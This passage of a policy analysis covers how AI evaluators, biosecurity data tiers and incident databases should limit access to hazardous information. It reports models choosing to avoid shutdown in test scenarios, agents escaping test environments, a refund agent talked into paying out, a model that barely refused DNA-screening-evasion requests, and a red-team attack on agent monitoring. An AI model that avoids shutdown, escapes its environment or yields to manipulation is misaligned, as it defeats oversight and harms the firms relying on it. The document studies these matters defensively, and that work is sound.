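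Evaluators are often short of time too. Under the Code, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had a week for GPT-5.5. SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra, receiving the model on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November, about 15 working days later.

That assessment shows how much even the lowest access level can add. With OpenAI's biological filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading checks on DNA orders, while earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Someone testing only the version with full production safeguards would have missed the problem, because its filters blocked every request before and after the change.

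Charnock and colleagues think that frontier developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. They may be right, but they reviewed existing practice and didn't measure how much more evaluators find at each level. The case for AL3 rests largely on studies of open models, since no outside evaluator is known to have tried it on a closed one. Deeper access can also reveal details of a model's design that a competitor could exploit. Researchers have worked out such details from the probabilities a model assigns to words.

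### When a model has already read the test

AI developers train models on enormous amounts of public text. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may memorise them, and its score then reflects memory more than ability. This is called contamination. It makes a model look more dangerous than it is when the test measures capability, but could make it look safer when the test measures safe behaviour, because the model may have learned which answer the testers want.

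Restricting access to the questions is the most obvious way to keep models from being trained on them, so the VCT's secrecy has a purpose beyond keeping information from attackers. The protection is incomplete because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's computers has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to train on them.

Holding back part of a public test can help to detect contamination. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions from the public version of WMDP because they were sensitive, but those questions could also serve this purpose. If a new model did far better on the public biology questions than on the private ones, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

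Evaluators can also use material too new to have been in the training data. The Chrome test used flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the results would support. Twenty-one results are too few for a precise score, and new material works only until somebody publishes it or a later model trains on it.

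An easier method is to put a marker string, often called a canary, in every file of a test. The string is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. Anyone can also ask a finished model to complete the string, and if it does, it was almost certainly trained on a file containing it.

Marker strings work only if developers look for them. They also fail when someone copies the questions into a forum post and leaves out the string, so a model that can't complete the string may still have memorised the test. Developers therefore also need to search for the questions themselves, though rewritten or translated questions are much harder to find than exact copies. Reflection AI lists removing contaminated material as a step in preparing its data for both initial training and later reinforcement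 learning.

### Training on accounts of AI misbehaviour

Incident archives and published test results add to the public text about AI systems that deceive people or escape control. Models trained on that text might learn to expect such behaviour from an AI and imitate it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four versions of a fairly small model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

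The researchers trained one version of the model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including fiction about evil machines. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total and described AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents included news articles, research papers and film plots.

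The researchers then gave each version 4,174 scenarios and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table gives the share of bad choices:

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
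| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra accounts of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra accounts of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly helped, but the list flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main training stage, many of which were presumably harmless. Adding good examples worked much better and didn't require removing any documents. Extra accounts of bad behaviour did modest harm in the situations they described and none elsewhere.

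Developers normally train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe. After this stage, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still made bad choices in 34% of the first group of scenarios. The version with extra good examples did so in 9%. Surprisingly, the version with extra accounts of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But they also found that some other ways of adding such accounts did lasting harm, so the result seems to depend on how and when the accounts are added to the training.

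This is good evidence that text about AI affects a model's choices between written options, but much weaker evidence about the effect of incident databases. The models took no real actions. They were also far smaller than current ones. Reflection AI trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, more than 40 times as much text as these models were trained on. The researchers wrote over seven million documents about bad behaviour, while the AI Incident Database held fewer than 5,000 reports in early 2025. An archive that small would probably have a tiny effect by comparison, unless a developer gave it extra weight.

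Developers seem to think that training text matters. OpenAI lists the composition of its training data among the changes that improved GPT-6 Astra's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Developers can also filter out text containing hazardous knowledge, such as parts of biology, but that is a separate use of filtering.

These results give the keeper of a public incident archive little reason to hide accounts of misbehaviour from human readers. A keeper who is still worried could put a marker string on every page, so that developers could exclude the archive from training while anyone could still read it. Records could also describe what the system should have done, since good examples had by far the largest effect. However, later models trained without the archive would know less about past failures and be less useful to people who study those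 failures.

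## Five levels of access to hazardous biological data

When a developer filters hazardous biology out of its own training data, the data stay online for anyone else to use. In February 2026, researchers in biosecurity, AI and law proposed restricting some of these data at the source. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data about pathogens (organisms that cause disease) into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, with stricter conditions at each step. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), written by an overlapping group and published in *Science*, makes the same case. The proposal is probably the most detailed tier scheme for any kind of hazardous information.

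### How the levels work

The level depends on what an AI model could learn from the data:

| Level | What a model could learn | Condition for access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in the rows below | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits |
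| 2 | How certain animal viruses cross between species, persist or escape detection | Accredited identity | Also physical security keys and hidden marks in the data |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use | Also a secure research environment and decoy data |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance | Also facial recognition and fuller records of where data came from |

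The level names are modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated. A genetic sequence on its own usually belongs at level 1, even if the virus is dangerous to handle. Data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour belong at level 3 or 4, because Bloomfield and colleagues think it would be hard for a model to infer that link from sequences alone.

Nearly all biological data would stay at level 0. The senior author, Jassi Pannu, called 99% "a pretty good guess" in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Bioinfohazards*, but said that nobody keeps a count. She expected the top two levels to affect dozens of laboratories at most. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers endorsed data controls in general.

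The lower levels mostly make users identifiable. Pannu objects to the current practice of letting people download such data anonymously, and thinks even minor barriers would deter lone actors and small groups. Once users have accounts, software that does not read the data can flag a researcher who downloads an unusual amount in the week before leaving a job, or an account suddenly used from another country.

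Several of the stronger controls aren't ready. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that hidden marks may not survive editing, and that software needs months to learn how a particular user types. Keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research project, even from the system's administrators, "may be very difficult or impossible".

### Bringing the code to the data

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds data they can't take away. They submit a program, the system runs it on the data, and a checker examines the results before the results leave the system. British researchers have used one such system, OpenSAFELY, since 2020 to study patients' health records without seeing them.

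These environments usually follow a set of rules called the Five Safes:

- Safe people: the operator verifies each user's identity and may require training.
- Safe projects: users sign an agreement that limits them to work in the public interest.
- Safe data: the system holds only what the project needs, and offers summaries in place of raw data where possible.
- Safe settings: programs run on isolated computers that accept no connections from the internet.
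- Safe outputs: checkers look for private information and, in this proposal, for dangerous biological content.

The last rule is the hardest to apply to AI. A checker can read a table of averages in a few minutes, but a trained model may have memorised some of the data, and it has the ability that the levels are meant to restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar users from exporting the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Scientists could use such a model inside the environment but couldn't publish it for others to build on.

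Existing environments have shown that the approach works for health statistics, but not that it works for training large AI models, which would need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

### Does withholding data weaken a model?

The scheme assumes that a model will be bad at tasks involving viruses if it has never seen data about them. Two developers had already produced some evidence for this. The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, trained one version with viral proteins and one without, and the second did noticeably worse on viral tasks. The developers of Evo 2, which works with DNA, left out viruses that infect complex organisms. Pannu, who took part, said that the model's performance on related tasks was then effectively random. But the Evo 2 team had no unfiltered version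 for comparison, so it couldn't measure the filtering's effect.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins, and tested them on three prediction tasks. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and hardly changed their results on other proteins.

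The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. One task was predicting the effects of changes to a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the missing data. This restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The researchers trained each model only once and used a single design, and their tests measured prediction, which falls far short of the ability to cause harm.

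Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about Evo 2 in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. When they retrained it on some of the excluded viruses, it also improved quickly on close relatives held back from the retraining, but much less on more distant ones. They also found that, even before retraining, the filtered model contained more useful information about viruses than its poor answers suggested.

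Filtering looks more durable in models trained on ordinary text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that its filtered models withstood more retraining than earlier work had tested. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the filtering for less than $100.

If retraining is this cheap, data is the only expensive ingredient left, which is a good argument for restricting it. Maiwald and colleagues also found that a model mostly got worse only on the virus families they had removed from its training data, so data on other families couldn't easily fill the gap. But their experiment also shows a weakness in the data-level proposal, which two of them worked on. The proposal covers only newly created data, and the sequences they used were already public, so the levels wouldn't have stopped anyone from repeating the experiment. Restrictions would help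 most at levels 3 and 4, where the data comes from costly laboratory work and much of it doesn't exist yet.

Some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. The proposal for the five levels acknowledges that the levels will need redrawing if future models can infer a virus's behaviour without laboratory measurements. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) projects that biological AI tools will keep relying on large datasets, but that doesn't establish which datasets matter most.

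### Who decides, and how to appeal

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write classification rules that bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Before starting an experiment, a scientist would propose a level, and a local or regional committee would check the proposed level by a guaranteed deadline. The board or its delegates would review the most worrying experiments.

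A scientist who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body. The proposal requires this because of problems at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees control access to human genetic data. Those committees can take months to decide, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The NIH also funds much of the research it oversees, so the proposal favors a separate board.

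They also criticise existing research rules for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that two committees could easily read differently. Yet their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They expect the board to replace it with specific lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Those lists would decide most real cases, but they have not been written yet.

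Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, since a dataset published in one country is available in all of them. The United States doesn't yet have one set of rules for its own agencies. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) calls federal biological data "ungoverned" and recommends replacing the agencies' incompatible agreements with a single tiered framework.

### When an outbreak begins

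Restrictions would end for data about any pathogen that was causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because people designing tests and vaccines need such data immediately. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, applies this exception to early 2020. Scientists shared the new virus's genome openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells, and vaccine makers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

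The genome itself would probably have been at level 1, where registration causes little delay. But the blogger thinks the laboratory studies that followed might have been at level 3 or 4. An expert panel, which might not yet have met, would then have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The blogger admires the proposal but concludes that open data matter most when the case for restricting them is strongest.

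The exception might also be too narrow. Pannu points out that vaccine designers knew which protein to target because of years of research on the earlier SARS virus. That virus wasn't causing an outbreak in 2020, so an exception for the pathogen behind the current outbreak might not have covered the older data. Approved specialists could still have used that data, but newcomers would have had to apply for access.

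A government could avoid the delay by automatically lifting restrictions on data about the new pathogen and related ones when a health agency declares an emergency. But it could never fully restore the restrictions afterwards, because people would have copied the data.

### Two other ways to vet users

The NIH already uses tiered access for All of Us, a research programme that collects health data from volunteers. According to All of Us' *Data Access Tiers*, anyone can see the Public Tier, which contains only aggregate figures. Registered researchers can use the Registered Tier, which has individual health records, survey answers and readings from wearable devices. The Controlled Tier adds genomic data.

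To reach the upper two tiers, a researcher needs an employer that has signed an agreement with the programme. The researcher then verifies their identity, completes training and signs a code of conduct, according to a guide from ORAU. All of Us' *Data Access Framework* calls this authorisation a "data passport", because the programme approves people rather than each project. Researchers must still describe every project, and All of Us publishes the descriptions so that outsiders can check how researchers are using the data.

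A passport is faster than project-by-project approval and seems adequate when the main danger is a breach of privacy. At Biosecurity Data Level 3, where misuse of one dataset could affect everyone, it makes sense to approve each project as well as the researcher. Publishing project descriptions could also help at that level, although some would need careful wording to avoid pointing readers to dangerous lines of research.

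The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, addresses the AI tools instead of the data. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, rate each tool from 1 to 4 by how useful it would be for causing harm. They then ask whether the user wants to download the tool or only send requests to a copy that the developer hosts:

| Risk of the tool | Who can use a hosted copy | Who can download it |
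|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users | Legitimate users with a reason |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a reason | Legitimate users with a specific project |

Hosting lowers the requirement by one step because the developer can watch how people use the tool and cut off anyone who misuses it. A person who downloads the tool can remove its safeguards and pass it on.

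The checks also become more demanding. For an "identifiable, legitimate" user, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and a connection to a relevant institution. A user who must also have a reason for access might show official identification on a video call and provide evidence of scientific work, such as publications. For access tied to a specific project, the developer reviews grant documents or speaks to a colleague of the user who knows the plans.

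These checks favour people at famous universities. Experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed worried that the checks would disadvantage scientists at new or poorly funded institutions, particularly in the Global South, and one wanted a person rather than software to judge each application. The framework so lets applicants explain an unfamiliar affiliation. *Know your scientist*, a three-tier proposal modelled on banks' checks against money laundering, relies more on institutions to vouch for users. It would also screen a tool's outputs and monitor users' behaviour over time. Companies that host tools could adopt the proposal without a new law, but it would make access harder for anyone without an institution.

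Developers have their own reasons to resist restricting access to their tools. The University of Virginia blogger, who sits on promotion committees, writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that these committees have only recently begun to value openly released software. Most would give a scientist little credit for a restricted release, and the scientist's laboratory would have to keep paying to host the tool.

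### What would work for AI failure records

AI failure records are mostly text, and a short extract can cause as much harm as the full record. A limit on downloads protects a biological dataset because a model needs many measurements to learn from, but it would not protect the refund wording, which fits in one sentence. Anyone who reads the wording can remember it and rephrase it later, which would also remove any hidden mark.

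A secure environment works only if people can use the data without reading them. This suits a researcher who wants to count how many agents failed in the same way or measure how long companies took to respond. The researcher's program could read the confidential logs and export only summary statistics. An engineer looking for the cause of a failure has to read the logs, and checking outputs can't remove what the engineer remembers.

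A secure environment has one promising use that biology doesn't suggest. A keeper could test the refund wording on a competitor's model there and report only whether the model failed, without showing the competitor the wording. The competitor would have to place a copy of its model in the environment, because otherwise the wording would pass through the competitor's servers, and few companies would hand over their most valuable property for this. Even then, a company whose model failed would probably need the wording to fix the failure.

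Developers can classify dangerous-capability tests in advance, as scientists do with experiments, but they can classify an incident only after it happens. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (Aveggio, Carter and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing general scores for biological AI tools and giving detailed findings about dangerous abilities only to vetted developers, researchers and security officials.

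The rules on deadlines and appeals need the least adaptation. A researcher could challenge a refusal, and a company could argue that a keeper had classified its report too low. The equivalent of the outbreak exception would be to open a record once criminals are using a flaw against many firms. This would be easier to justify than the exception in biology, because many attackers would already know the flaw.

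## Which parts of a record to restrict

The eight cases differ in who holds the records, who may read them and how long everyone else has to wait. In this table, the gatekeeper is whoever decides what readers may see.

| Case | Record | Gatekeeper | Who can read the technical detail | Delay | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, mostly from the press | Editors | Anyone, if the press printed it | None | Everything |
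| Software vulnerability databases | Flaws in software | The finder and the software company | The company and sometimes other affected firms | Often 30 to 90 days | A description, the affected versions and usually a fix |
| Capability clearinghouse (proposed) | Dangerous capabilities | A government coordinator | Lead agencies, and other defenders as needed | No deadline | Notice after everyone else |
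| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and capabilities | Member companies | Six developers | Indefinite | General statements |
| Incident reports required by law | Serious incidents | Regulators | A few government offices | Until an annual summary, in three US states | The summary; none required in the EU |
| Agent incidents of 2026 | Escapes from test environments | The developer | The developer and investigators it chose | Days to months | The developer's account and some outside reports |
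| Capability tests | Questions, answers and scores | Test makers and developers | Developers and chosen evaluators | Scores at release; dangerous answers never | Verdicts, most scores and a few whole tests |
| Biosecurity Data Levels (proposed) | Pathogen data | A Pathogen Data Board | Users approved for that level | Until an outbreak | Nearly all biological data |

Almost all of these schemes keep the most dangerous technical detail from the public. The exception is the AI Incident Database, which would publish such detail but seldom receives it. Most of the schemes also release something in general terms, even if only a yearly summary.

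Frontier Model Forum members share the details with competitors without promising to tell regulators, while the reporting laws require reports to regulators but not to competitors. Neither arrangement gives independent researchers access. The delay before publication also varies. A software company usually knows the date on which a flaw will become public, but a capability report could stay secret forever.

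Most of the schemes also open or close a record as a whole. The exceptions are the CVE system, which publishes a description of a flaw but normally leaves out the steps to reproduce it, and the documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice, which marks each item with its intended readers. Restricting individual fields makes more sense, because the fields of one record can differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

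### What each reader needs

Outsiders should nearly always be able to learn that a record exists. Otherwise they can't count incidents, apply for access or ask why a regulator hasn't acted on an incident. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep national registers of the most capable models, with details of each model's size, training, security and test results. At first, only approved officials could read the entries. The public could use a search page to check whether a developer had registered a particular model, but could see almost nothing else.

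McKernon and colleagues fear that thieves or saboteurs could use the locations of data centres and the names of people with access to a model, and that test results could show people how to misuse it. But some of their precedents are more open than their proposal. The EU's chemical register publishes how each substance is classified and labelled, and keeps only the full composition and the manufacturing process confidential. A factory worker needs the warning on the drum more than the recipe, and a firm that runs a refund agent similarly needs warnings about the model more than its confidential details. They also argue that a closed register would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from developers. That may be true, but these are reasons of convenience and don't show that the information is dangerous.

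Revealing that a record exists is a serious hazard only when the record concerns a capability that nobody thought possible. In that case, the database's keeper could add the finding to a published count for its category and reveal the rest later.

Firms need the system's name and version to find out whether they are exposed. The name alone is of little use to an attacker, since the same model may have thousands of users and no obvious weakness. The stronger objection to naming the system is that companies would report less if every report brought bad publicity. That risk is smaller where the law requires the report, so a regulator could publish the model's name once firms have had time to protect themselves. A voluntary scheme may have to replace the name with a general description, such as "a refund agent built on a language model".

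Regulators use the harm field to set priorities, and customers use it to judge whether they should worry. But a precise figure, such as €40,000 lost in one weekend, might attract people who had never thought of cheating a refund agent. Publishing losses in bands, such as €10,000 to €100,000, would reduce this risk a little and still let researchers follow trends.

The class of cause is the general reason for the failure. Every firm with a similar agent can use it, especially the part about the missing payment check. The keeper still has to choose how broad to make the class, because a label that identified the type of argument the customer used would give an attacker a starting point.

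Participants in a 2026 workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modelling similarly supported sharing higher-level lessons widely and keeping detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which reports their views, describes risk models that set out the steps by which an AI system could lead to harm and estimate each step, such as the chance that one stage of a cyberattack succeeds. Participants suggested that a risk model's structure may often be more useful than its numbers, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

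Jackson and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about this, because they also list structural components among the things to reserve for trusted bodies. They were reporting opinions, and nobody tested what readers did with either kind of information. Still, the distinction works well for failure records. The missing payment check is part of the structure of the refund failure, and other firms can learn from it. The share of attempts in which the wording worked is a number, useful mainly to a thief estimating how many tries to allow for, and it would probably differ at another firm.

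Whether to publish a fix depends on whether it still works once attackers know about it. A payment limit outside the model still works, but a list of blocked phrases doesn't because attackers can avoid those phrases. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for models that developers use in their own research and operations. They say that describing safeguards, which are meant to catch particular violations, might reveal a specific weakness, while describing alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, generally will not. They therefore want the public to get an outline of the safeguards, and regulators and trusted third parties to get the details.

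The only people who need the steps to reproduce a failure are the model's developer, competitors whose models may share the weakness, and the few researchers who check the fix. A regulator can usually manage without the exact wording of those steps but must be able to demand it, or it will have to rely on the developer's account of what happened.

Transcripts can reveal anything the keeper has removed from the other fields, so they should be at least as restricted as the most sensitive information they contain. Investigators need the original transcripts to work out what happened, but most other technical readers can use an edited extract.

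The names of people in a record are mainly useful to the database's keeper, who may need to ask the reporter a question or warn someone the incident harmed. An investigator may need them too. Engineers at other companies can learn just as much from a record that says "an employee" or "a customer".

### When to open a field

A keeper should open a field to a wider group when the expected harm this prevents exceeds the expected harm from leaks. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The probability of a leak rises with the number of readers.

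Suppose that each reader has the same small chance, p, of leaking the field at some point in the record's life, whether through carelessness, a break-in or on purpose. The chance that a particular reader does not leak it is 1 − p. If the readers are independent of one another, the chance that none of n readers leaks it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

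1 − (1 − p)^n

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same expression for the chance that a group of conspirators gives itself away in a given period.

Suppose a keeper is considering letting 200 people read a field that five can read now, and the chance p that any one reader leaks it is 0.1%. The chance of a leak would rise from 0.5% to 18.1%, or by 17.6 percentage points. The flaw will do 10 units of harm if nobody fixes it, where a unit might be €100,000. The wider group would raise the chance of a fix by 20 percentage points, preventing 2 units of expected harm.

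| Field | Harm if it leaks | Extra expected harm from leaks | Expected harm prevented | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | 40 | About 7 | 2 | Keep closed |
| Class of cause | 1 | About 0.2 | 2 | Open |

A leak of the steps does more harm than the unfixed flaw alone because many more thieves could then exploit the flaw. The table slightly overstates the benefit of opening the class of cause, since readers who don't have the steps would probably find fewer fixes. But the benefit is more than ten times the harm, so opening this field would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of a fix by only 2 percentage points.

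It might still be worth giving a smaller group access to the steps. With 25 readers, the chance of a leak is about 2.5%, and expected harm is 0.8 units higher than with five readers. If the 20 newcomers raised the chance of a fix by 12 points, they would prevent 1.2 units. In this example, each new reader of the steps adds about 0.04 units of expected harm, so each must raise the chance of a fix by at least about 0.4 points to justify access. A specialist in this kind of failure could easily do that, but the hundredth general reader probably couldn't.

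One well-chosen outsider can be very useful. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This single case doesn't show how many an average reader would find.

### How much the numbers matter

The value of p is the weakest part of the example, because nobody has measured it for AI records. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* provides the nearest evidence, estimating p from three secrets that eventually came out. In a scandal over FBI forensics, which might have involved up to 500 people, the estimated rate was about one leak per 4,100 people a year. For the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, with up to 30,000 people, it was about one per 240,000. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later amended some of the equations,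 but the conclusions still hold for groups of constant size.

A reader would reach the 0.1% in the example after about four years at the FBI rate, but only after more than two centuries at the PRISM rate. That difference is enough to change the decision about the steps. With the other numbers unchanged, opening them to 200 readers breaks even when p is about 0.026%, which a reader at the FBI rate reaches in a little over a year. The steps could therefore stay closed if the secret had to last for years, but it might make sense to open them if firms needed only a few weeks to install a payment check.

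Neither rate fits AI records well. Both are based on secrets that got out, which overstates the risk of a leak. But they also count everyone who might have known the secret, which makes the risk per person look lower than it is. A "reader" of an AI record may also be a whole company, where dozens of employees can open the file and a single break-in exposes it. Even the FBI rate could be too low for such a reader.

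Readers aren't independent, either. If 50 of them use the same secure system, one break-in could expose all their copies, but having 50 users doesn't make the system 50 times easier to break into. For the same p, shared risks make the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula gives.

The calculation also assumes that attackers have no other way to get the information. If they had a 50% chance of finding the wording themselves, a leak would add only half as much harm, and the harm from opening the steps would fall from 7 units to 3.5. At a little over 70%, the harm from opening them would equal the benefit. AI tools that help attackers find flaws therefore strengthen the case for openness, because secrecy prevents less harm.

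Jackson and colleagues suggest varying uncertain numbers to see how much the result changes, and worrying less about those that barely affect it. Opening the class of cause would still be the right decision even if p were 1%, because it would cause about 0.8 units of harm and prevent 2. The decision about the steps depends heavily on the numbers, so the keeper should get estimates from more than one person and record the assumptions behind them.

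### One record for four readers

Applied to the refund case, the scheme would give each group a different version of the record:

| Field | Public | Vetted researchers | Developers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System | A refund agent built on a language model | The underlying model | Its name, version and settings | Its name and version, and who runs it |
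| Harm | €10,000 to €100,000 lost | €40,000 lost in one weekend | The same | The same, with evidence |
| Class of cause | The model gave way to a customer, and nothing outside it checked the amount | Also the type of wording | The full analysis | The full analysis |
| Fix | Put a payment limit outside the model | Also the results of testing the fix | Also changes to the model | Also proof that firms have acted |
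| Steps to reproduce | Withheld | For an approved study | The exact wording | On demand |
| Transcripts | Withheld | Edited extracts, in a secure system | Logs without personal details | Originals on demand |
| People | Withheld | Withheld | A contact at the delivery company | Names if an investigation needs them |

"Developers" here means the company that made the model and any competitor whose model may have the same weakness. The delivery company already has the whole record. Other firms with refund agents are in the public column because the public version contains the advice they need most. A firm that wanted to test its own agent could ask its supplier to run the test.

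A keeper could justify giving researchers more access than the public because researchers need to check claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes levels of access that separate openness about evidence from openness about dangerous capabilities. The most open level includes code, data and overall results. The next removes sensitive prompts, model weights or attack details. A more restricted level gives sensitive material to vetted people who want to repeat a study or look for weaknesses. If the delivery company claimed that its payment limit had stopped the fraud, a vetted outsider could check the claim without the wording becoming public.

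These versions should change over time. For example, the public could see the model's name after six weeks, once firms have had a chance to install a limit. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop generally thought that important new evidence should trigger an update to a risk model, in addition to scheduled updates. Database operators could likewise review a restriction when criminals start using the wording, when a much more capable model comes out, or when a developer reports that its fix has failed.

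### Who decides what to leave out

A company that edits its own record has a reason to remove whatever embarrasses it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside evaluators who review a developer from within, suggests limits on such edits similar to those proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The developer could remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

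This rule is good but leaves a large gap. Almost any bad finding is commercially sensitive, so someone outside the company should approve the cuts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also considers letting a developer block all the findings, as long as the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review. People would then know that a record exists even if the rest of it is secret.

Charnock and colleagues would let developers decide which information about internal models to report publicly and which to report privately until the risks are clearer. Their four priorities for disclosure are the behaviours a company monitors and how it would respond to them, the main differences in ability between its internal and public models, its safety measures, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their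 use of internal models changed significantly.

Two of the risks they identify don't involve an attacker. If a company revealed that it was moving much of its computing power to internal AI research, competitors might speed up their own. And if companies had to publish their findings on their internal controls, some might avoid examining those controls closely. A keeper who uses the test above should count both risks against publication, although they are even harder to estimate than leaks. The proposed solution to both is to give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties, who can keep them confidential.

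Regulators can't rely on companies to volunteer those details. One developer promised to tell governments about any model that posed a serious risk it hadn't brought under control, but said only that it "may" include the model's relevant characteristics, test results and plans for reducing the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this promise 50% because the wording was so vague. Regulators will therefore probably need a law to get the access listed in their column of the table.

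### Flaws without a fix

Suppose no amount of training makes the model resist the refund wording. Then showing the steps to more people can't raise the chance of a fix, so the benefit in the example falls to zero. The class of cause is still worth publishing, because firms can protect themselves with a payment limit that doesn't depend on the model. The steps should go only to people who are testing such protections or looking for a new approach.

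When no fix is in sight, the steps also have to stay secret for longer. At the FBI rate, 200 readers would have about a 39% chance of leaking them within ten years, compared with about 1% for five readers. A keeper should therefore admit fewer readers in these cases, even though outside ideas would be most welcome then. A leak would be permanent, because high-risk information can't be recalled once it is on the open web, as Axios says of biological data.

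Some protections need more than a payment limit. For a biological design tool, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests attaching a signed digital certificate to each design, recording the functions the user asked for. DNA suppliers could then check an order for signs of harmful intent. The field-by-field approach works quite well here because, to set this up, suppliers would need to know that their current checks might miss some of the tool's designs, but not which requests had produced them.

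Restricting fields doesn't protect whoever reports a flaw from legal trouble. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop suggested safe harbours for developers, evaluators and government bodies that disclose a danger before it has a remedy. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends that developers state how quickly they will respond to independent researchers' reports and what they will do, which should make researchers less likely to publish everything.

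### Models that anyone can download

When the refund agent runs on an open-weight model, the keeper doesn't know who needs the warning. Thousands of firms may have copies, and the developer has no list of them. The public record should therefore name the model, its version and the payment limit from the first day. Waiting six weeks would leave most affected firms uninformed.

Keeping the steps secret also becomes somewhat less useful. A thief can try millions of wordings on a private copy without any company noticing, so attackers are more likely to find the flaw without a leak. But firms may keep using the old version for years, so a leak could do harm for longer. The keeper should probably still withhold the exact wording at first, but plan for it to become common knowledge.

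A dangerous capability in an open-weight model needs nearly the opposite treatment. If a record says that a particular model can be trained further to help with a biological weapon, the model's name may be the most dangerous field, because an attacker could use it to find and download the model. The public version could describe only the type of model and the general risk. Companies that host copies of the model would need its name to decide whether to remove it, but there may be too many of these companies to keep the name secret.

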